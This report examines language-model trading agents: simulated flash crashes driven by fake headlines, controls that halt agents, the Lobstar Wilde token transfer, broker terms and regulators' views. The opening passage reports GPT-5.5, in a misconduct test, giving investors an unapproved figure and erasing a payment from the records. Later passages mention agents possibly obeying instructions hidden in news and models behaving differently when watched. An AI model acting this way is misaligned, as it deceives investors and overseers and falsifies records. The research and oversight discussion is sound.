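These are fairly small models, but Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested leading models in other simulations of financial misconduct. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company. It told investors that $180,000 remained for them, although the company's lawyer had not approved the figure. At the founder's request, it removed a $35,000 payment to him from the records. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite board minutes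 to show that the board had approved the payment.

In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice but, after the founder had told it to stop, warned the investors not to rely on it. These runs show that the problem seen in 2023 had not disappeared, and that one model can respond to the same request in opposite ways. They don't show how often such failures would happen at a real company, because Lynch and colleagues had searched for situations that produce them.

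### Three models and a fake headline

An agent can also do damage without breaking any rule. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each trade a single position, then simulated a market full of agents that trade the same way.

Each model received 108 market snapshots, three times each. Each snapshot combined one of nine recent price changes, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise, with one of three stocks and one of two positions, either just bought or showing a 3% loss. Half of the snapshots included an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The model held 300 shares and had to answer with buy, sell or hold, and a number of shares.

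After the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole position. Without the headline, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

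Wang and Saxena then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The table gives the share of decisions to sell.

| News item | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake press release about the technology company Emulex, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the hacked account of the Associated Press, 2013 | Almost always held | 99% | 96% |
| Fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Almost always held | 99% | 90% |
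| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Nearly all of Luna's responses to the Associated Press and Pentagon items said that the news needed confirmation. Gemini's caution was less useful because it seems to have depended on recall of a famous event, which would not help against a new hoax. When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the 2013 original did, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, usually because it recognised the hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, it sold 96% of the time, as shown in the table.

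### How 400 agents cause a crash

In the simulation, agents trade a single stock with a true value of $100 over one hour. Each agent owns 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, roughly the time the popular open-source program TradingAgents takes to make one. The agents' decision times are staggered. To avoid millions of calls to the models, Wang and Saxena made each agent buy and sell at the frequencies they had measured.

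Other traders, who know the true value, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. A steady seller therefore pushes the price down until these value traders buy as fast as the seller sells:

fall in dollars = shares sold per second ÷ 80

This formula is a simplification of the simulation, but it accounts for most of the results.

| Source of the selling | Shares sold per second | Fall by the formula | Average fall in the simulation |
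|---|---|---|---|
| Program selling 120,000 shares in ten minutes | 200 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Program selling 220,000 shares in five minutes | 733 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents after the headline, selling about 112,000 shares in four minutes | 467 | 5.8% | 9.6% |

The agents sold fewer shares than the ten-minute program but took less than half the time. Their orders also arrived in blocks of 300 at irregular intervals, which probably explains why the price fell further than the formula predicts.

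Wang and Saxena counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. One fake headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and all runs with 300 or more. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever of the three models the agents followed. The price recovered within minutes as the value traders bought, but the agents' owners had lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings. Someone who had sold the share short before posting the headline would have profited without hacking any of the agents.

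The agents could also make a crash worse without an attacker or false news. The five-minute selling program, based on the 2010 sale, lowered the price by 9.2% on its own. The price fell 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents in the market and 23.7% with 800. DeepSeek agents sold when the price dropped and their positions were losing money, which was when the market was least able to absorb their sales. Gemini agents had a much smaller effect because they did some buying during the dip, and Luna agents had no effect.

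When 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fall grew from 17.3% to 35.9%, because more of them sold before the value traders could respond.

### Why the exchange pause did not start

Wang and Saxena added a version of the American price bands, set 5% above and below the five-minute average price. After the fake headline, the bands never triggered a pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents.

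The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. Suppose the price is $100 for one minute and then falls evenly to $92 over the next four. The five-minute average at the end is $96.80, and the lower band is $91.96. The share has fallen 8% but is still just inside the band.

During the larger crash, the bands paused trading twice per run and reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%. The average fall after the headline, however, was still 8.2% with the bands in place. Real bands share this weakness, but their reference price moves only in steps of at least 1%, so it could lag further behind a falling price than the simulated one. Real bands might therefore sometimes catch such a fall.

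### Halting an agent or selling its shares

Wang and Saxena also tested three controls that act on the agents themselves:

- A freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes if the price drops unusually fast within one minute.
- A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. It comes with a cap of 300 shares per agent.
- A source check lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

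The freeze and the loss limit are ordinary code outside the language model, so they work without waiting for its answer. The table shows the average fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | Ten-minute sell program | Five-minute sell program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No control | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange price bands | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
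| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The source check works perfectly against the headline because the simulated hoax has no second source. Real outlets copy each other, so a real hoax could appear to have one. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. The four historical hoaxes also came through a wire service, a hacked news account or accounts that looked official, so all four would probably have passed a check of the sender's name.

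With the loss limit alone, 6% of the headline runs became flash crashes, because many agents sold before any of them had lost 3%. The freeze reacts to the market's price instead of each agent's losses, so it can block sales by agents that are still in profit.

A stop-loss order uses the same trigger as the loss limit but sells the shares instead of halting the agent. With a stop-loss at 3%, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the share losing more than half its value. The first agents to reach the threshold sold, and their sales pushed others past it. In a calm market, each share sold lowers the simulated price by $0.0004. At that rate, if 400 agents sell a total of 120,000 shares almost at once, the price falls by $48 before the value traders can do much. Each sale has a larger effect as the market becomes more volatile.

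The freeze didn't prevent these collapses, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. The five-minute sell program ended in a collapse in all 150 runs, even with the freeze on. The ether crash on GDAX in 2017 was a similar chain reaction in a real market.

A stop-loss may still be a good choice for some investors. A halted agent still owns the shares, and if the company is failing, its owner would have been better off selling. Wang and Saxena tested part of this objection by lowering the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held on. With the freeze and loss limit, the price stayed close to the new value. But the value fell only once in this test. If it had kept falling, the owners of halted agents would have kept losing money.

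A stop-loss protects an investor and does little harm when no one else has one. It becomes dangerous when many agents have the same one, but each owner can't see how many others do and has little reason to give theirs up.

The controls can also halt trading when there is no crash. A single agent's sale of 300 shares moves the calm market by 12 cents, so a few sales close together can look like the start of a crash. In an hour with no shock, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so the Gemini agents were frozen for an average of 24 minutes of the hour. Raising the threshold from three to five times the normal variation in price reduced these false halts to 0.2 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini, and the controls still prevented most of the damage.

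Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for language-model traders and found that none describes a way to halt trading independently of the model. Seven of the designs have public code, and none of that code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. The paper for one of the seven, QuantAgent, describes a stop-loss and a separate agent to manage risk, but the code contains neither. These are research programs, and a broker's own checks would still apply if someone connected them to a real account.

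### Better models and shared mistakes

If different models made independent mistakes, one agent's bad purchase would often offset another's bad sale. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether models' mistakes are independent. They asked seven models how they would trade in 64 situations and removed the part of each answer that responded to the gap between the price and the true value. They then compared what remained across the models, such as reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions.

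Pairs of models with higher scores on general tests of ability had more similar remainders. Coming from the same company had no significant effect on this similarity, so buying agents from several companies may not provide much variety.

The practical importance of such similarity follows from a standard formula. If each of *N* agents has a remainder with variance σ², and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is

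ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*N*

Only the second part shrinks as more agents join. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010. The variance would be about 0.0002 with 100 independent agents, but with the correlation they measured, it is about 0.010, roughly 50 times as much. Adding another thousand agents would hardly change it.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model is in six of them, so the pairs are not 21 independent observations. The remainders are also not necessarily mistakes, because two good traders should react similarly to the same analyst's opinion.

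Ross and colleagues then put three models in a simulated market with random traders. When the models received accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as models replaced random traders. The result reversed when every model also read eight comments per round claiming the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, and the average pricing error with only language models trading was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

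If the true value of a share jumps to $120 while its price is still $100, an accurate agent buys. An agent that relies on the comments estimates the value at $92 to $96 and sells, as does every other agent that read them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

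Three models with three runs each are too few to establish that greater ability causes larger errors. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the errors may come from obeying an instruction hidden in the news. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that the same agreement between agents can improve or distort prices, depending on whether the information they share is true.

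In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve System staff economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding with language models in place of people. They found less herding than many people had feared. Participants in such experiments have some private information and can see what others have done, and a herd forms when they ignore their own information and copy others. The models relied mainly on their private information. They made rational decisions 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for people, according to Blockworks' *Thursday Links*. When explicitly told to maximise profit, however, the models could be led to herd in cases where copying was the rational choice.

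Hansen and Lee's result is compatible with the simulated crashes. Their models had different private information and chose whether to copy each other. In Wang and Saxena's market, the agents didn't copy each other, but nearly all of them read the same headline and reacted the same way. A market of language models could have fewer fads and bubbles than one run by people and still be more vulnerable to a single false report.

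In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside rule-based programs. They want to learn what makes the models' decisions similar and whether stress makes them more similar. The project was still under way in June 2026.

That month, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said in a speech, *Agents of change*, that the simulations could also test possible remedies. One is to build public policy goals into the agents' own objectives. Another is a control that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty models caused a crash. She added that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

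### What simulated markets leave out

Deeper markets take more agents to crash. Wang and Saxena's settings resemble a thinly traded share. In a market ten times as deep, it took about 3,000 agents instead of 300 to cause a crash almost every time. That is still far fewer than the more than 150,000 agentic accounts that the broker Robinhood had reported by September 2026, but those accounts don't all own the same share or use the same model.

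The number of willing buyers also matters. With twice as many value traders, 200 agents never caused a flash crash after the headline, although 400 always did. With half as many value traders, the price fell 31.6% with the five-minute sell program and 400 agents. Nobody knows which setting is closest to a real market in a panic. The simulated value traders know that the share is worth $100 and never leave, whereas many buyers withdrew in May 2010. But a real market may attract outside buyers, whom the simulation omits.

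Assumptions about ordinary traders can strongly affect how often a simulated market crashes. In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to choose realistic settings for a simulated bitcoin market, though no language model traded in it. The market crashed in 17.6% of runs with these settings and in 0.8% of runs with settings drawn evenly from a broad range.

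Real agents also work at different speeds. When each simulated agent had its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of headline runs and 600 crashed it in 97%. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. After the headline, a mixture of the three models was hardly safer than DeepSeek alone. The mixture deepened the five-minute crash less than DeepSeek did, because a third of its agents followed Luna.

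Using measured frequencies instead of live decisions seems to be a smaller problem. In 15 runs, Wang and Saxena had Luna make each decision after the headline live, with prices that its own agents had already moved. The market crashed in 14, the same number as with measured frequencies. But people replace their models quickly, and TradingAgents now defaults to GPT-6 Sol, which is newer than any of the three.

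The largest gap is in the instructions. Researchers wrote all the prompts and usually gave every agent the same one, while real owners may ask for anything from saving for a pension to making a quick profit. What owners ask for should matter, since Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, found that models consistently follow the strategy they are given. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found no study that had measured herding among agents trading live, so researchers can't yet say whether real instructions vary enough to keep agents from acting together.

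### Errors about the news and errors in the goal

When an agent sells on a false headline, it may have misjudged the news, or its goal may be incomplete. Wang and Saxena's experiments changed the news and the instructions one at a time, which helps to separate these explanations.

Luna doubted the hoax Associated Press tweet and held its shares, but it believed the hoax Emulex press release and sold. Its instructions were the same in both cases and did not need to say that false news is a bad reason to sell, so the sale was an error of judgement.

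Judgement can't be the whole explanation, because the agents also overshot when the bad news was true. Each sold its whole position in one order, without regard to the effect on the price. The required answer was a direction and a number of shares, with no price limit. This resembles the missing price term of May 2010, except that the researchers deliberately kept the agents simple, so no owner had cared about price and forgotten to mention it.

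Agents responded differently to the same headline when their goal changed. Wang and Saxena added one sentence describing the investor, such as a buy-and-hold saver, a value investor or a day trader. Across five descriptions, DeepSeek's selling rate fell from 100% to 67% and Luna's from 77% to 53%, because the agents of savers and value investors didn't sell. An owner who wants to hold shares for twenty years but doesn't say so has therefore left out information that would have affected the trade.

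A clearer goal could also make the market less stable. Luna had never sold because of falling prices alone, but it did when given the description of a momentum trader, someone who follows price trends. With one agent in five following that description, 400 Luna agents deepened the five-minute crash from 9.2% to 12.7%. The momentum agents did what their owners would have wanted, so the problem is closer to conflicting interests than to ambiguity.

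Better instructions are also unlikely to make an agent better at judging news. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six general-purpose agents and found that they bought the shares with the best news, although the news didn't predict returns. The agents earned as much without headlines as with them. In tests of different prompts, rules changed how much the agents invested but not which shares they bought.

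## Language-model agents with real money, and the regulators' response

On 22 February 2026, a language-model agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire holding of a cryptocurrency, worth about $450,000 on paper, instead of the intended gift of about $300. Three months later, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect such agents to share-trading accounts. Under the broker's terms, customers bear any losses from their agents' mistakes. Officials have since suggested new controls on trading agents, but few of these are binding, and the head of the SEC doubts that AI needs a new set of rules.

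### How Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens

The fullest account is *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the agent's builder, pashpashpash. He ran the agent on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI agents. For some weeks he gave it no money and let it talk only to him. Then he gave it a wallet with $50,000, an account on the social network X and access to crypto trading systems, and told it to "be himself and have fun".

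Strangers soon created a token named after the agent. They arranged for trading fees to go to its wallet, and one of them put 5% of the tokens there. The agent then read a book by the French writer Georges Bataille about squandering excess wealth, and developed a habit of giving money away. When someone on X begged for money, it bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, sent it to the beggar and posted a mocking comment.

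The trouble began when the agent crashed because its conversation included a tool name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed. The provider rejected every further request. OpenClaw can recover an overlong conversation by having the model summarise it, but the summary needed a request to the same provider, so it failed too. After the agent had been silent for more than six hours, the builder started a new session, which emptied one of the agent's three kinds of memory.

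| Where OpenClaw keeps information | What it held | After the new session began |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Recent messages, actions and balances, including the 52 million tokens from the stranger | Empty, though logs of the old conversation survived |
| Files of notes | The agent's personality, tools and long-term memories | Loaded automatically |
| A search index of the notes | The same notes, searchable by meaning | Still available, but the notes didn't mention the tokens |

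To prevent such losses, OpenClaw prompts the model to save anything important in its notes before summarising a conversation. But this step runs only when a conversation approaches its maximum length, and this one had ended with an error.

The builder told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It rediscovered its library, its followers and its habit of giving tokens to beggars, but not the 52 million tokens it held. The agent had checked its balance during the old session, and the post doesn't fully explain why it missed the tokens when it read the logs.

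Soon someone asked the agent for 4 SOL (about $320 in cryptocurrency) to treat an uncle's tetanus infection. The agent bought about $300 of its own token, then checked its balance and saw 52 million tokens. It mistook the whole balance for the amount it had just bought and sent all of it.

At the builder's valuation, each token was worth a little under one cent, so $300 bought about 35,000 of them. The agent could have found the right number by subtracting its balance before the purchase from its balance afterward. It could also have caught the error by multiplying the 52 million tokens by their price, which would have shown that the gift was 1,500 times too large.

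### Other explanations of the transfer

The builder's explanation directly accounts for the gift being the exact contents of the wallet. Some press reports instead blamed a misplaced decimal point, which would have produced that amount only by coincidence. The ratio of 1,500 alone doesn't rule out a decimal error, because a slip of three places would make the gift 1,000 times too large and the token's price was moving quickly.

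He also had access to the agent's logs, which outside reporters did not. But he isn't a neutral witness, because publicity increased trading in the token and the fees went to the agent's wallet. His account is still more convincing because he describes his own mistake in detail and rules out an attack, which would have been a more flattering explanation.

The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says that the agent misinterpreted the request for a donation. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) similarly describes a system misreading a plain-language instruction. According to the builder, however, the agent understood the request well enough to buy roughly the right amount, and went wrong afterwards when it read the balance.

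Accounts also differ on what the builder had asked for. He says he told the agent to have fun, while some press reports gave the goal as turning $50,000 into $1 million. According to Finder, his instructions were to "make no mistakes". The transfer would clearly be a failure if the goal was to make money or avoid mistakes, but less clearly if it was to have fun. The builder reports that the agent called it the hardest it had ever laughed. The cause is much the same in each version, because the agent had planned a small gift and an instruction to make no mistakes wouldn't have helped it identify the wrong number.

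The size of the loss is uncertain too. The builder puts it at $450,000, the OECD's entry at $441,000 and Finder at about $250,000. Each figure is the number of tokens multiplied by a recent price. The tokens were 5% of the whole supply, which was worth about $9 million at the builder's figure, and nobody could sell that many at once without driving the price down. The recipient could therefore sell them for only a small part of their paper value. The agent's owner had not paid for the tokens, and by the end of the day the wallet held over $300,000, six times what he had put in.

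### Whether the agent's goal was ambiguous

"Have fun" is a very open instruction. It seems to be missing a limit on gifts, since a competent stranger with $50,000 to spend would want to ask how much of it they could give away. But there is little evidence that the builder cared about such a limit beforehand. He knew about the gifts, found them amusing and had promised the agent whatever it wanted.

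The balance is a better candidate for ambiguity. "The tokens in the wallet" could mean the tokens the agent had just bought or all the tokens it owned, which would have been nearly the same before the stranger's gift. But no person had written the instruction to send that balance. The agent had worked out its own plan from old conversations, and the plan was clear about the intended value.

The transfer therefore resulted mainly from a faulty implementation. Like the router at Knight Capital, the program had lost a count it needed to determine when it had done enough. Knight's router could only follow its code, whereas Lobstar Wilde replaced the missing count with a plausible guess. Such a guess is harder to detect than a program crash because the agent carries on as though nothing were missing.

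### Agents in brokerage accounts and banks

Lobstar Wilde was one builder's experiment, but brokers have since offered ordinary investors similar abilities. Robinhood opened its service on 27 May 2026. InvestmentNews reported in *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026) that customers can connect agents made by other companies. The agents can then place orders themselves. By September, the service had more than 150,000 accounts.

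Robinhood's trading service for AI agents began with shares only. *Robinhood Bets on AI Traders With New Agentic Investing Push* (Oramas, 2026) lists options, futures, cryptocurrencies and event contracts among the planned additions. Robinhood also introduced a credit card that agents can use, with controls that let the owner approve each payment. Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull also launched trading agents for retail customers in 2026.

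An agent at Robinhood trades in a separate account and can access only the money the customer deposits there. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) gives the example of asking an agent to build a diversified portfolio from scratch. This request is ambiguous, because a fund of 500 American companies and a set of ten shares from ten countries could both count as diversified but carry different risks. A human adviser would normally ask about the customer's age, savings and plans before choosing.

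In October and November 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 of real money each to trade crypto futures, using the same prompt and the same numerical market data. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four lost money, and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than 60%. A single, roughly two-week contest can't separate skill from luck, but it does suggest that a general instruction to make money leaves the model to make the most important decisions, such as how much to borrow and how often to trade.

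British banks have moved more cautiously. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were working with the FCA to prepare trials with retail customers. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, expected the first consumer applications to arrive in earnest in early 2026 and thought the main new risk was how fast agents can act. In June 2026, Breeden said that consumers and merchants were still using agents mostly for recommendations, while people made the purchases themselves. *The Mills Review*, from the FCA, predicts that agents will take over more of these tasks and notes that regulation can speed up or restrict the change.

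Financial firms also use agents in their own work. In October 2026, the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of firms, which Business Quarter summarised in *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

| What the firm's agents can do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Take actions within set restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
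| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

A firm can appear in more than one row. The figures cover agents for every kind of task, including customer service and paperwork, so they don't show how many firms let an agent trade. They also measure the number of firms rather than the amount of money, so one large bank in the last row could matter more to markets than dozens of small firms in the first.

Well-documented errors by agents in ordinary brokerage accounts are hard to find, but this is only weak evidence that such errors are rare. A customer whose agent buys the wrong share has little reason to publish the records, whereas Lobstar Wilde made its mistake on a public blockchain, in front of thousands of followers. Many errors would also look like ordinary bad investments. If an agent buys shares that later fall by 20%, an observer would need to see the owner's instruction to tell whether the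 agent made a mistake or took a risk the owner wanted.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation protects American investors when a brokerage firm fails, replacing up to $500,000 of a customer's missing assets, including up to $250,000 in cash. It does not cover losses from an agent's bad trades at a solvent broker, because no assets are missing.

Finder compared the published terms of the main platforms and found that they all place the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

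| Platform | What the terms say about risk | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | The customer assumes all risk for trades by a connected agent, which Robinhood doesn't supervise or audit | Separate account, notification of each trade, option to disconnect the agent at any time |
| Public | The customer alone must decide whether a strategy is suitable and check the instructions | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
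| SoFi | The customer makes the ultimate decision on every trade | Customer sets the rules in advance and can test them on past prices |

Coinbase's terms likewise warn that an agent's output may be inaccurate and make customers fully responsible for their own trading.

There is a reasonable case for these terms. The customer chooses the agent, writes the instruction and keeps the profits, and a broker that had to cover every loss would be insuring strategies it knows nothing about. The case is weaker when the error has nothing to do with strategy. An ordinary customer can't easily tell whether an agent has lost part of its memory, and even Lobstar Wilde's builder says he knew about the danger and still missed it.

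SoFi's wording also stretches the meaning of "decision". Customers who set a rule in March have in some sense decided on every trade it triggers, but they may not have foreseen the trade it makes in October. The judges in *Quoine v B2C2* faced a similar question about a fallback price a programmer chose long before anyone traded at it.

Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, which should settle some disputes quickly. If the customer wrote "sell 50 shares" and the agent sold 500, the records show the error. The records are less useful if the customer wrote "reduce my risk before the election" and the agent sold everything just before prices rose by 10%. The customer may have wanted to sell only a few of the most volatile shares, but the agent's action also fits the instruction. Under the current terms, the customer would bear the loss either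 way. If brokers or AI companies ever have to share such losses, the parties will have to decide what vague instructions meant.

A broker's private terms don't settle what the law requires of it. In June 2026, seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to SEC chair Paul Atkins about this problem. They pointed out that brokers were offering agentic trading while disclaiming any duty to supervise or audit the agents, and that the AI companies behind the agents operated largely outside securities regulation.

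Several of the letter's 13 questions were about responsibility: whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's own legal duties, when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and what liability developers have. Another was whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order sizes. The letter also urged the SEC to revisit the issues behind a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in automated advice, which the agency withdrew in 2025.

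The members asked for answers by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported finding no public reply by 13 August.

### The Bank of England's growing concern

The Bank of England has said more about autonomous trading than most regulators, and its tone has changed. In October 2025, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Jonathan Hall had told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time. In April 2026, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said that firms had not yet used agents in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly. Bruce (2026) reported in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* that members of parliament had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. The Bank disagreed and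 pointed to its simulations of herding among agents.

In her speech at the end of June, Breeden warned that agents could amplify market stress if they respond alike, especially if their objectives drift away from "original goals or public policy objectives". An agent that drifts from its original goal has failed its owner, but one that ignores public policy may be serving its owner perfectly, for example by selling before everyone else in a panic. Better instructions from the owner could help keep an agent to its original goal, but the owner has little reason to write instructions that make it follow public policy.

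Breeden's idea of building public policy aims into agents' objectives may be hard to carry out. Suppose an agent has to protect its owner's savings and also avoid making market falls worse. When prices drop 6%, the first aim favours selling and the second favours waiting. Unless someone ranks the two aims, either action fits the instruction, so adding the aim of protecting the market has made the objective ambiguous. If they are ranked, either the owner accepts a worse result or the public aim has no effect during a market fall, when it matters most.

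Her idea of a market-wide kill switch for faulty models would require a way to establish, perhaps within a few minutes, that models had caused the disruption. Existing market-wide breakers respond only to a fall in a share index, which anyone can measure. In the simulations by Wang and Saxena, freezing only the agents prevented most of the damage, but the researchers knew which traders were agents, and a real exchange might not.

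Breeden also said that existing rules had not been written with autonomous agents in mind, and she doubted that people could realistically approve everything an agent does. Experience with ordinary algorithms supports her doubt. Citigroup's trader clicked "OK" on a window that showed the value of a $196 billion order. Someone who receives dozens of requests from an agent every day will probably not read most of them as carefully as an order of that size requires.

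She still wanted a human to answer for the model. According to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's report on her appearance, *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), this was because AI models are like teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. Her position is compatible with her doubt about approvals, because a manager can be responsible for an agent's trades without seeing each one beforehand.

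A week later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) suggested that firms might rely more directly on autonomous AI for trading decisions if it began to outperform older models in tests. The report also asked whether regulators have the information and powers to notice and contain the combined behaviour of many agents. A firm can test its own agent thoroughly and still not know how many competitors use a similar one.

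The report identified a conflict in using language models for payments, because a model may respond differently to the same request, while a payment system has to produce one certain and legally final result. In Lobstar Wilde's transfer, the agent's guess became an irreversible payment as soon as it reached the blockchain.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in a speech listed on the Bank of England's *Speeches* page as *Principals and Agents*. In economics, a principal delegates a task and an agent carries it out, perhaps with different interests or knowledge. In *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jakubowski (2026) summarised Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Hall had raised similar dangers in 2024 when discussing imaginary programs.

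The committee's latest position is in the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on 26 November. It says recent incidents have shown a growing risk of agents acting against the objectives their developers and users intended, particularly as agents work together and take on more complex tasks. The committee called for strong access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, including by outside specialists such as Britain's AI Security Institute. It also agreed that intervention should be proportionate and that regulators should aim to contain disruption rather than prevent all of it.

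The committee also considered harm from agents that do exactly what their owners want. As Business Quarter explains, agents could move deposits and investments so quickly that banks and regulators would have less time to respond. Suppose a million savers each tell an agent to keep their money somewhere safe. Each instruction is sensible, but a rumour about one bank could lead all the agents to withdraw money from it within minutes. The savers left out nothing that concerned their own interests, so the problem is conflicting interests rather than an ambiguous goal.

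### Whether existing rules are enough

Several weeks before he received the House members' letter, Atkins (2026) said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that it was understandable but wrong to treat AI as so unprecedented that it needs an entirely new regulatory regime. He placed it in a series of inventions that includes the telegraph, the ticker tape and the electronic order book. He argued that the SEC should leave the choice of models to firms and keep its existing principles, under which firms answer for the results of the tools they deploy and tell investors how they use them.

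Atkins's main example was the SEC's treatment of electronic trading systems in the 1990s. The agency first let them develop under case-by-case guidance, then wrote dedicated rules once it understood them better. He acknowledged that opaque models, errors spreading between firms and misuse by criminals could cause harm, but argued that rules based on today's technology would soon be out of date.

The history of order checks partly supports his argument, since a limit on the value of an order works whatever caused the error. But a detailed rule about OpenClaw's memory might be useless within a year. The builder says a newer version had apparently already fixed the fault behind his agent's crash.

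Atkins says that firms are responsible for the tools they deploy, but this principle works less well for agents that customers connect themselves. At Robinhood, it isn't clear which firm deploys the agent. The AI company built the model, the customer chose it and wrote the instruction, and the broker gave it access to its systems. Each could argue that one of the others is responsible. The SEC could clear this up without regulating the technology, by saying which duties stay with the broker whatever software the customer uses. The House members asked for something close to this.

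Existing principles also apply mainly to individual firms, whereas Breeden is partly concerned with the combined effect of many agents. Several hundred agents could sell on the same false headline while every broker complies with its duties and every agent stays within its limits.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion among people from banks, technology companies and universities. Some noted that long-standing principles such as consumer protection apply whatever technology a firm uses. Members working on unusual, high-impact uses of AI thought firms might still need specific controls for some of these systems, such as preset circuit breakers. The two positions are compatible if the law states the required result and each firm chooses controls to suit its own system.

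The group also discussed whether AI-driven markets create any risk that ordinary algorithmic trading does not. Members pointed to the scale of AI's effects and to its nondeterminism, which makes testing harder. An older algorithm that passes a test will pass it again, but an agent that behaves well in 99 runs might fail in the hundredth.

Some members warned that kill switches can themselves cause damage, for instance if switching off one system blocks payments elsewhere. Members also expected human oversight to become harder to maintain as agents move from back-office work to dealing with markets. One suggested that firms might have to monitor the parts of a system in real time, not only its output. The Lobstar Wilde case gives this suggestion some support, because the agent's output was an ordinary transfer of tokens it owned and the fault was missing information in its memory.

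In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents represent the world so differently from people that nobody can fully specify their objectives in human terms or verify them from outside. A mismatch between an agent's goal and its owner's would then be undetectable. He proposes dividing markets so that one part can still run on human decisions, and adopting simpler rules for central banks.

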